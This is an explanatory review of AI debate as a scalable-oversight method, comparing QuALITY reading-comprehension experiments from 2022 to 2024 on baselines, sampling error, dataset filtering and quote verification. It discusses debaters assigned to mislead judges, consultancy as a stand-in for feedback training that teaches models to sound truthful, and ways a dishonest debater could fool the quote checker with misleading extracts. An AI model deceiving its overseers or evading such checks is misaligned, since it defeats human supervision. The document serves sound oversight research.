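# Replication and generalization failures in AI debate experiments

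## What does a debate experiment measure?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides which answer to accept. Researchers treat it as a form of scalable oversight, the effort to let people keep checking AI systems whose abilities exceed their own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Work on it continues in papers such as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which grew out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

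In early debate experiments with language models, researchers reported large gains in judges' accuracy. Later experiments with other questions and models often produced smaller gains, and sometimes none. Part of the disagreement is about debate itself, but part comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

The word "debate" also covers a different technique, in which several models discuss a question to reach a better answer than any of them gave at the start. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) mentions its use in translation, text assessment and mathematical reasoning. It also cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that, on reasoning tasks, such discussion does no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses. This technique aims to improve the models' own output, whereas debate as a form of supervision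 aims to help a weaker judge decide whether to believe the models. Results from group discussion are therefore poor evidence about debate before a judge.

### The proposal

A person can show a model how to do an easy task. When a task is harder, the person may be unable to do it but still able to tell a good attempt from a bad one; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. For still harder tasks, judging fails too, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find. The judge might still recognise the flaw once somebody points it out, and debate rewards an opponent for doing so.

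In the 2018 version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. "AI Safety via Debate" proposes this as a way to train the agents, which play against each other many times with the verdict as the reward. After training, a user can take the answer without running a debate.

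"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow one line of dispute down to a statement that the judge can assess correctly, instead of listing every consideration for and against the two places. The judge has to be competent only about that final statement.

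The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and agents trained to win should learn to be honest. If it is false, the same training rewards agents for misleading the judge.

Complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve problems, gives some support to the claim. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a million. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again names the false part, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge can therefore catch the false total with some addition and one easy check.

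With two perfect debaters, a judge who can run only fast computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, including problems that would take the judge exponentially many steps alone. The 2018 framework assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest debater that uses exponentially many.

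These results assume perfect players and error-free judges. Irving and colleagues worried that people might hold on to their existing beliefs or be unable to follow the argument. They wrote that whether the central claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### One debate from question to verdict

Debate is meant for supervising systems more capable than people, and in 2018 no suitable systems existed to test it on. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters some information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for greater ability. They also changed the rules for the experiments. The proposal lets each agent pick its own answer, even if both pick the same one, but the experiments require one agent to be honest and the other to lie, since an honest agent that wins against any liar shows that honesty is the best strategy.

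The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used no language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and each committed to a label, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a small image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it picked the true label 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

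Most later work builds on a version from New York University. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a text, rather than a picture, from the judge. They took the questions about old science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the story, and because it was invented, the judge could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge.

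In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and one of their published transcripts shows the whole procedure. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour. In the correct answer, she joins him on a prospecting hike that turns up no radioactivity, and they have lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike.

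The experimenters assign each debater one answer and otherwise give both the same instructions. In each of three rounds, the debaters write at the same time, using at most 150 words each, and see each other's arguments only after the round ends. They may quote the story, and a program marks each quotation that matches the text word for word.

The honest debater opened with lines about searching the hills and eating sandwiches. The dishonest debater quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes, which does appear in the story. In the second round, the honest debater replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. A program that only matches strings could not have caught this, because the quote was real but came from a later scene. A human judge who had never read the story chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

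A debate experiment measures the judge's accuracy, which is the share of questions the judge gets right, usually out of a few dozen to a few hundred. The result describes a judge whose knowledge is artificially limited and models that the experimenters prompted, rather than trained, to debate. Kenton and colleagues, who also worked with prompted models, point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

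### What to compare the accuracy with

We can't tell whether an accuracy of 76% is good unless we know how the judge would have done without debate, so researchers compare debate with three other conditions.

In direct question answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge. Their expert judge gets the full text, and its score is a reasonable ceiling for what debate could achieve.

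Consultancy lies between them. One model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chat models on people's ratings. When raters cannot tell true from false, that method teaches a model to sound truthful. The consultant therefore defends the wrong answer in half the runs, which also gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate. The consultant gets twice as many words per round as a debater, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument in both settings.

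For model judges, Khan and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Condition | What the judge has to go on | Judge accuracy | Debate's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | Question and two options | 48% | +28 points |
| Consultancy | One model, wrong half the time | 54% | +22 points |
| Debate | Two models on opposite sides | 76% | |
| Judge with the text | The whole story | 92.5% | −16.5 points |

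The experiment thus gives three measures of how much debate helps. Judges score 22 points higher with debate than with a single, possibly dishonest adviser, and 28 points higher than they do alone. The third measure is the share of the gap between judges alone and judges with the text that debate closes. That gap is 44.5 points, and debate, at an unrounded 75.6%, closes 27.6 points of it, or about 62%. Khan and colleagues call this measure the performance gap recovered and report 60% on a larger set of questions. On the headline figures, consultancy recovers about 13%.

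In consultancy, the judge sees each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%. The 54% score means that the judge accepted the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The 22-point gain therefore measures how much an opponent helps a judge who can barely tell whether the consultant is right. A chat model in ordinary use is probably right more than half the time, which is why Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it selects as correct.

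The judge alone scored 48% because it had two options and no story, so it could only guess. This low baseline left room for a 28-point gain. On a closed task, which has no hidden text, a judge might already be right 80% of the time, and no method could then add more than 20 points. A closed task also has no ceiling to compare against, because there is no text to give the judge. Gains in points therefore can't be compared directly across the two kinds of task.

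A study can also correctly report that debate beats consultancy even though the judge would have done just as well with no help. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They would see strong evidence for debate in a significant lead over direct question answering, or even a score that matches that of a judge who can read the text.

### Replication and generalization

A replication fails when researchers repeat an experiment with the same questions, models, prompts and number of rounds but get a different result. Such a failure casts doubt on the original result, which may have been due to chance or to a choice that nobody wrote down.

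A result fails to generalize when it holds in the original setting but not with new data, new models, a new judge or a changed protocol. This can happen even if the original experiment contained no mistakes.

A failure to replicate can be hard to tell apart from a failure to generalize. Kenton and colleagues included QuALITY among their tasks and followed the set-up and prompts of Khan and colleagues where they could, but they used Gemini models as debaters instead of GPT-4-Turbo. They chose the most persuasive of four samples for each argument, while the earlier study chose from sixteen. They also generally picked the wrong option at random, while Khan and colleagues used the wrong answer that readers had rated the best distractor. A random wrong answer is presumably easier to refute. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two studies' results on QuALITY, so calling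 such a difference a failed replication would claim too much.

Generalization matters more than replication for debate, because the method is meant to supervise AI systems on questions that nobody can check, and reading comprehension is only a stand-in for those questions. An effect that replicated every time with science-fiction stories but never appeared with anything else would be of little use.

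### Sampling error

Two results can also differ by chance, because each experiment uses a limited number of questions. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 for each of their nine tasks. If a judge gets 70% of 128 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 128), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points, in either direction. The judge's accuracy over all questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 78%. Two experiments of this size can easily differ by 5 points even if the judge's underlying accuracy is the same in both.

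Five of the nine tasks are closed, and pooling their 640 questions narrows the interval to roughly 3.6 points, if logic puzzles and chemistry questions can be treated as a single population. Running both protocols on the same questions also helps, because then only the questions on which the verdicts differ affect the comparison. If debate and direct question answering gave different verdicts on 30 of 128 questions, debate would have to be right on at least 21 of the 30, a lead of 9 points overall, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

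Question sets in this literature vary a good deal in size. Khan and colleagues used 47 questions in one comparison and 400 in another. At 76% accuracy, the confidence interval is about 12 points either way for the smaller set and 4 for the larger. A large number of judgements can obscure how few questions were used. Their main test with human judges collected 953 judgements, but on the same 47 questions. Collecting more judgements per question averages out differences between judges and between transcripts, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 47 questions were chosen.

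## Do the first results repeat on the same reading task?

Researchers have run debate experiments on QuALITY at least seven times since 2022. Debate did not help judges in the first two. It did help in 2023, first with human debaters and then with language models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested other models on the task, and one person reran the best-known experiment for about $60.

### Two null results in 2022

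Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers through the freelancing platform Upwork. A writer read a story of about 5,000 words and wrote an argument of at most 500 characters for one of two answers, with one to three short supporting quotations. Neither side replied to the other. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer and 50 cents for an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

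The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They could open the story for only 90 seconds, enough time to look something up but not to read the whole story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Nobody judged the same question twice.

Quotations from both sides raised workers' accuracy by about 5 points, but adding arguments to the quotations did not help. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had misled most hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best decoy. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The scores differed on the other questions, but the three conditions ranked in the same order.

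A survey of 91 workers offers a possible explanation. In it, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, and ignoring them made no significant difference to accuracy. Workers were also about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation attached to it. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was at fault. The arguments had been written independently, so no one pointed out flaws in the other side's case, and the theory of debate depends on someone doing that.

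Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this suspicion the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, so that each question came with two arguments and two rebuttals. They also selected the judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them five minutes with the story for each judgement instead of 90 seconds.

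The judges could abstain, and after reading the arguments and rebuttals they answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly. With only the quotations and the story, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% wrongly. Parrish and colleagues then changed the pay so that judges earned the most by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, and judges scored 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant, but judges did worse with the arguments in every comparison.

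Poor arguments do not seem to be the reason. Raters scored a sample of the arguments out of ten, based on whether they could think of a better one, and every category averaged above 7. About 90% of rebuttals on the correct side and 85% on the incorrect side addressed the argument they were meant to attack. The raters did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two partly defensible answers, so debates over them may have no clear winner.

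### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters in 2023

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. The judge could no longer read the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. They replaced the freelancers with 19 people who served as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They let the judge question the debaters after each round, and they compared debate with consultancy instead of with a reader who already had the quotations.

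After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and also decided whether to continue. The final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before any deduction, a judge who put 80% on the correct answer scored −0.32, and one who put 90% on it scored −0.15. Another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn something from it. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0.

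Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. This was the first clear gain for debate on QuALITY, but the evidence for it is thin. The reported p-value is 0.04, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points. Data collection was also uneven, because the team collected debates from February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the set of participants changed over those months. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for these problems and still favored the interpretation that debate helped.

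They didn't measure how well judges did alone, but unaided judges would presumably have been right about half the time, since in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for the human experts, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

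GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which raised the consultancy accuracy that debate had to beat. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the correct answer, choosing it 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues thought this was because catching a clumsy lie gives the judge strong evidence, while finding no lie leaves the judge unsure.

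### Models as judges

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model for both the debaters and the judge. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument over several rounds, so he gave each debater a single turn. Neither debater saw the other's argument. A program marked which quotations came from the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only those.

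On 500 questions held out of training, the judge scored 73.1% before any training of its own, while a blind judge that saw only the question and the two options scored 67.2%. Radhakrishnan then trained the judge and the debaters together. After 50 steps, the judge scored 77.7% and a blind judge trained on the same questions scored 67.0%. The gain from debate grew from about 6 points to about 11. The experiment had no consultancy condition and no human judges, so its results can't be compared directly with the New York results.

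Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges, and their GPT-4-Turbo debaters used the most persuasive of 16 samples for each argument. With model judges, debate's 22-point lead over consultancy comes from 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy on a separate set of 400 questions with every judge model they tried.

For the human test, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate did better both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). People who saw only the question and the options were right 60% of the time. That baseline comes from only 24 questions and is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the 28-point gain over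 unaided people is much less certain than it looks.

### Why did nulls turn into gains?

| Experiment | Debaters and judges | Judge's view of the story | Rounds | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers; 194 crowd workers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 1 | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers; 16 selected freelancers | All of it, for 5 minutes | 2 | 72% | 75%, quotations without arguments |
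| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Student debaters and researchers in both roles | Quotations only | Judge decides | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | GPT-4; the same pool of people | Quotations only | Judge decides | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 in both roles | Quotations only | 1 | 73–78% | 66–67%, judge alone |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo; 21 people | Quotations only | 3 | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
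| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo in both roles | Quotations only | 3 | 76% | 54%, consultancy |

The 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues were narrower than the later ones. They measured how much written arguments help judges who already have the evidence, because the judges could search the story and the comparison condition already included the quotations both sides had picked. From 2023 on, researchers measured the combined value of argument and evidence to judges who had neither, or who had only one side's selection. Judges who start near 75% accuracy also have less to gain than those who start near 50%.

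One later experiment closely repeats the 2022 contrast. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the models could only quote, could only argue, or could do both, as is usual. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had also found slightly higher accuracy with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. With model judges, adding arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer. This evidence suggests that the 2022 null result about arguments was sound, and that quotations supply much of the gain in the later experiments.

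The number of rounds is a weaker candidate. Adding a rebuttal in 2022 made no difference, and Radhakrishnan found a gain with a single turn and no rebuttal. Khan and colleagues tested up to six rounds with model judges, which were most accurate after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained against copies of themselves, judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. The evidence is less clear for human judges. In a quarter of the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

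Questions from the judge don't explain the gain either, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate in debates with and without them.

No one in this line of work separately tested the two remaining differences, the debaters' skill and the judge's access to the story. Michael and colleagues compared students with GPT-4, but no one gave the same judges debates by freelancers and by a debate team. The pilot for the two-turn study came closest to testing access, because its judges answered from the arguments and quotations before they opened the text. However, Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to pick judges and set the time limit, not to compare debate with and without the text. The hidden story and the changed comparison are the most likely explanation for the shift from a null result to a gain, but that is an inference across studies with different writers and judges.

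### GPT-4 debaters in 2023 and 2024

The two results with GPT-4 debaters appear to contradict each other. Michael and colleagues found that debate had no lead over consultancy, and a few months later Khan and colleagues found a clear one. Kenton and colleagues describe debate in the 2023 experiment as ineffective once GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. That is fair as a comparison with consultancy, but the debates were still useful, since judges began near even odds and were right 78% of the time after a GPT-4 debate.

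Both experiments used human judges, so their scores can be compared. With consultancy, judges scored 80% in 2023 and 78% in 2024. With debate, their scores rose from 78% to 88%. Whatever changed between the two experiments therefore seems to have helped debaters and made little difference to consultants.

A pilot by Khan and colleagues counts against the two obvious explanations, the newer model and the selection from 16 samples. It was run in November 2023 with the same version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues had used, and with no selection among samples. Debate still beat consultancy across 32 questions and 567 judgements. In all of Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 experiments, human judges who read finished debates scored between 86% and 92%.

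Khan and colleagues had not yet limited length in this pilot, so judges may have read more text in debates, which have two speakers. Debate stayed ahead when they equalised the word counts in a December pilot with 16 questions, and again in the main test. Length therefore can't account for the final result, but it may have inflated debate's lead in this earlier pilot, which matters most here.

The remaining differences are the prompts, the judges and the rule for ending a debate. Michael and colleagues said they might not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks adjusting their set-up with human judges before the main test, and fixed the number of rounds partly because the earlier judges tended to stop too soon. None of these researchers reran the 2023 prompts and rules with new judges, so it is unclear how much each difference affected the results.

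Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two results. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for debate's advantage over consultancy in 2023 runs from about −15 to +10 points. The 10-point advantage that Khan and colleagues later found with human judges is at the upper edge of that range. The 2023 experiment was too small to show that GPT-4 debates had no advantage, so people who cite it as a negative result should probably call it inconclusive.

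### Two attempts to repeat the gains

The experiments from 2022 to early 2024 came from an overlapping group of people. Samuel Bowman co-authored both null papers, Michael and colleagues' paper, and Khan and colleagues' paper. Radhakrishnan also co-authored the last of these. A habit or an unnoticed choice could therefore have passed from one experiment to the next.

Kenton and colleagues, whose paper shares no authors with the earlier ones, tested debate on QuALITY with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, ranging from the small open model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the tasks with a hidden text, including QuALITY, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone. They were less accurate than judges who could read the article, which also agrees with Khan and colleagues' results.

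Khan and colleagues reported that judges became more accurate as sampling made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters, but the increase was smaller, and choosing the best of several samples made little difference. With 128 questions per task, they would have had trouble detecting a small effect.

The closest thing to a strict replication is much smaller. For a project in an introductory course on AI alignment, Fleming ran the code that Khan and colleagues had published and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, each condition had 40 questions, and there was no selection among samples. The run took about four hours.

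| Condition | Fleming, 40 questions | Khan and colleagues, 47 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 65% | 54% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 76% |
| Judge with the text | 85% | 92.5% |

The 65% for consultancy corrects the 57.5% that Fleming reports. His judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant defended the correct answer and 13 times out of 40 when it defended the wrong one, or 52 out of 80 overall. Averaging the dishonest consultant's score with the debate score gives 57.5%, so the reported figure looks like a spreadsheet error. The correction reduces debate's lead over consultancy from 25 points to 17.5, with a 95% interval of very roughly 3 to 32 points.

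Debate's lead over the unaided judge was 42.5 points, or 17 questions out of 40, which is too many to put down to chance. We can learn almost nothing from the finer comparisons. The judge with the text got one more question right than the judge with a debate, so debate closed 94% of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge with the text, compared with about 62% in the original. The 94% figure is unreliable because three or four questions going the other way would change it a lot.

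Fleming also found that letting the judge ask questions lowered debate's score from 82.5% to 75%, a difference of three test questions. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did worse on their 400-question set when a model questioned the debaters, so if anything Fleming's result agrees with theirs, though he took it as a departure from the original paper.

His experiment shows that the published code gives debate a large lead on a fresh run, even without the compute-heavy sampling. It can't show much about the design, because he kept the same dataset, model and prompts. He had hoped to use a Llama model without the usual training for helpfulness and honesty, which Khan and colleagues had named as a gap in their work, but he could not get it running in time.

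### How large is the gain?

Debate has beaten consultancy in every experiment that hid the story from the judge and tested both methods, except in Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 condition. Its lead has varied, from 10 points with human debaters in 2023 and with human judges in 2024 to 17.5 points in Fleming's run and 22 points with Khan and colleagues' model judges.

Most of that spread comes from consultancy. Debate scored between 76% and 88% in those four experiments, while consultancy ranged from 54% to 78%. Human judges were right in about three quarters or more of consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo was right far less often, because it tended to accept whatever the single consultant told it.

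The gain over a judge with no help varies even more, from 6 points before the judge's training in Radhakrishnan's experiment to 28 for Khan and colleagues' model judges and 42.5 for Fleming's. Much of this difference comes from the unaided score, which was 67% for Radhakrishnan, 48% for Khan and colleagues and 40% for Fleming, whose figure is probably below half only by chance. Claude 2 did clearly better than guessing, so either the wording of the options revealed some answers or the model remembered some of the stories. Michael and colleagues had warned that models might remember the stories, which are in the public domain and probably in the models' training data.

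## How much of debate's advantage comes from the reading dataset?

Almost every gain described so far came from a small, heavily filtered part of one dataset, QuALITY. The dataset was built to test whether models could understand long documents, but its design and the filters that debate researchers added later happen to suit debate.

### Writing the questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, set out to collect questions that a reader could not answer by skimming. They hired 22 freelance writers, half of whom had taught English or literature. Each writer read a text of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten four-option questions about it. They paid writers $12.50 for each set of ten, plus $1.20 for every question that careful readers answered as intended and most hurried readers got wrong.

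Five crowd workers then had 45 seconds to search the text and answer each question. Three to five others answered it after reading the whole text with no time limit. These careful readers also judged whether the question had one best answer, how much of the text a reader needed, and which wrong option was the best distractor. Of 7,620 questions, Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 that had a clear majority answer and that most careful readers considered unambiguous. The hard subset is the 3,360 of these, about half, that most of the timed workers got wrong. As a final check, three new readers answered a sample, and their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

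"Hard" therefore means hard to answer in 45 seconds, not necessarily hard to judge. A question can enter the subset because a keyword search doesn't lead to the decisive passage, even if anybody could answer it after being shown that passage. A debater who has read the whole story can point the passage out. Careful readers thought most hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of the text, but for nearly a fifth they thought a sentence or two was enough.

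### How debate researchers narrowed the set

Khan and colleagues used only the Project Gutenberg stories, which are mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. From the hard subset they kept questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. They also required that the writer's answer match the majority's, and that readers had judged, on average, that the question needed more than a sentence or two of context. They then reduced the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor.

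For human judges, they also removed questions with options such as "all of the above", and they used each story only once so that nobody could learn about it from an earlier debate. This left 200 questions. They could not have added many more, because the parts of QuALITY with public answers contain only 204 Gutenberg texts.

Michael and colleagues had applied nearly the same filters. Kenton and colleagues took their QuALITY questions from the 400 that Khan and colleagues had used with model judges. Those questions already had only two options each, so the wrong answers were probably the best distractors there too, even though Kenton and colleagues used random wrong answers in other tasks. Their QuALITY result therefore comes from testing new models on questions that Khan and colleagues had already used.

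Each filter can affect how well debate does. Requiring careful readers to be unanimous removes ambiguous questions, on which an honest debater may have no advantage. But this filter requires people who have read everything and know the answer. Someone supervising an AI system on questions beyond human ability has no such readers, so they can't pick out the clear questions in advance. Some doubtful questions got through even with careful readers. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers afterwards, the debaters called 10% completely arguable and another 3% more wrong than right.

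Using fiction keeps the judge's opinions, as well as their prior knowledge, out of the debate. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test questions about politics or ethics, or judges with strong existing views, which had worried Irving and colleagues in 2018.

The length of the stories also matters. The median is about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Khan and colleagues recommend the dataset partly because a story that long contains lines that can support either answer. The best distractor, a wrong but tempting answer, makes the judge's task harder and gives the dishonest debater a real case to argue. In other datasets, models assigned a wrong answer often conceded.

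### The quotation tool

Khan and colleagues told their models to put tags around anything they quoted. A simple program checked these quotations by removing the punctuation, changing everything to lower case and searching the story for the same string of words. It labelled matches as verified and other tagged quotations as unverified, and it ignored quotations without tags.

The quote-verification tool helps an honest debater a great deal because each verified quote gives the judge true information about a story the judge has not read. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell that it was invented.

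The program that verifies quotations can't catch misleading extracts. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed the captain was a traitor", a debater could quote only "the captain was a traitor" and the program would mark it as verified. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a character's question as a statement. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

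Part of debating well on this task is copying quotations accurately. GPT-4-Turbo mostly used verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues think this probably helps explain why it beat Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker debaters more often made up quotations or used short ones.

Kenton and colleagues object that such a tool may be unrealistic. When people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, there may be no agreed text for a program to check each claim against. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence, such as published sources, simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They concede that a strong model may also know things that it can't cite and that no tool can easily check. How well results on QuALITY generalize to other settings depends largely on how often debaters will have checkable evidence.

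### Answering without the passage

The argument that every quotation informs the judge assumes that the judge starts with no information, but some judges may start with a little. Khan and colleagues' unaided human judges were right 60% of the time, though that score is uncertain enough to be compatible with guessing. They also answered different questions from the judges in the debate test, so the gain over them may partly reflect the difference in questions.

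It is also compatible with answer options that contain clues to the correct answer. Pang and colleagues trained models on the questions and options alone, without the texts. The best of these scored 43.3% on all questions and 38.2% on the hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They minimized overlap between the writers of the training and test questions, so a single writer's habits are unlikely to explain these scores.

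A rough calculation converts the result to a two-option score. Suppose the model recognises the correct option in a share *k* of the hard questions and guesses on the rest. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.382, so *k* is about 0.18. With two options, the same model would score 0.18 + 0.82/2, or about 59%. The true figure is probably lower, because debate researchers keep the most tempting wrong option, but cues in the options alone could produce a score close to the 60% for humans.

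Memory probably doesn't explain the human score, since few judges would have read these old stories. It could explain a model's score, though GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% unaided, which is no evidence that it remembered the answers.

That score doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the judge remembers some stories from training. A model might not recognise a story from the question alone, but recognise it once a debater quotes a few lines. If some judges do, part of debate's gain comes from the judge's own memory. Testing on stories published after the judge model was trained would remove the doubt.

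### Evidence or argument?

Debate could raise accuracy on QuALITY for two reasons. The debaters might expose flaws in each other's reasoning, which is how the method is meant to work. Or they might find the relevant lines in a long story and pass them to a judge who cannot see it, in which case debate on QuALITY is mainly a search method.

Other research on the dataset shows that many questions can be answered by searching the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that process long texts, reused 202 of the QuALITY questions and found that a reader could solve most of them by extracting paragraphs. In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), the PaLM 2-L language model worked from short summaries of each text and looked up one to six pages in full. With four answer options and no opponent, it answered about 87% of questions correctly. That score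 covers both easy and hard questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the debate results.

Pang and colleagues had argued the opposite, that extracts alone are not enough. Even when they selected up to 300 words of each text by searching for sentences that resembled the correct answer, their best model scored only 78.3%, about 15 points below human readers. But they tested much weaker models, which may have scored lower because they read the extracts poorly.

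In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with texts normally hidden from the judge, every judge model, even Gemma 7B, the weakest, did best when given the article. They concluded that a judge uses information best when given it directly rather than through an oversight protocol. The 2022 null results are consistent with this, since judges who already had the evidence gained nothing from written arguments. However, those judges had little time and their debaters were freelancers, so the results don't show whether skilled debate would help a fully informed judge.

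In the most direct test, Khan and colleagues compared quotations with arguments. The judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues explain that a model defending the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words than in the story's. They kept arguments in the main experiments because people find them natural to read and because real use of language models would include them. Human judges also seem to have relied mainly on the text, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly used quotations to decide.

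Kenton and colleagues infer that checked quotations contribute more to accuracy than argument does. They add that extra rounds of debate did not help on QuALITY, so pointing out flaws in an opponent's answer may have no benefit.

This goes slightly too far, because two debaters who can only quote still look for lines that damage each other's case. Khan and colleagues removed the arguments but kept the competition over evidence. They ran this comparison only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so it's unclear whether people would do better with quotations alone.

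In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human experts, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, yet their judges were right less often, so the amount of evidence was not all that mattered. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the decisive line, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote it.

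Arguments can also help judges in ways that quotations alone can't. In the debate about Teena and the hike, both sides quoted real lines, and the honest debater explained the order of the scenes. Without that explanation, the judge might have remained undecided.

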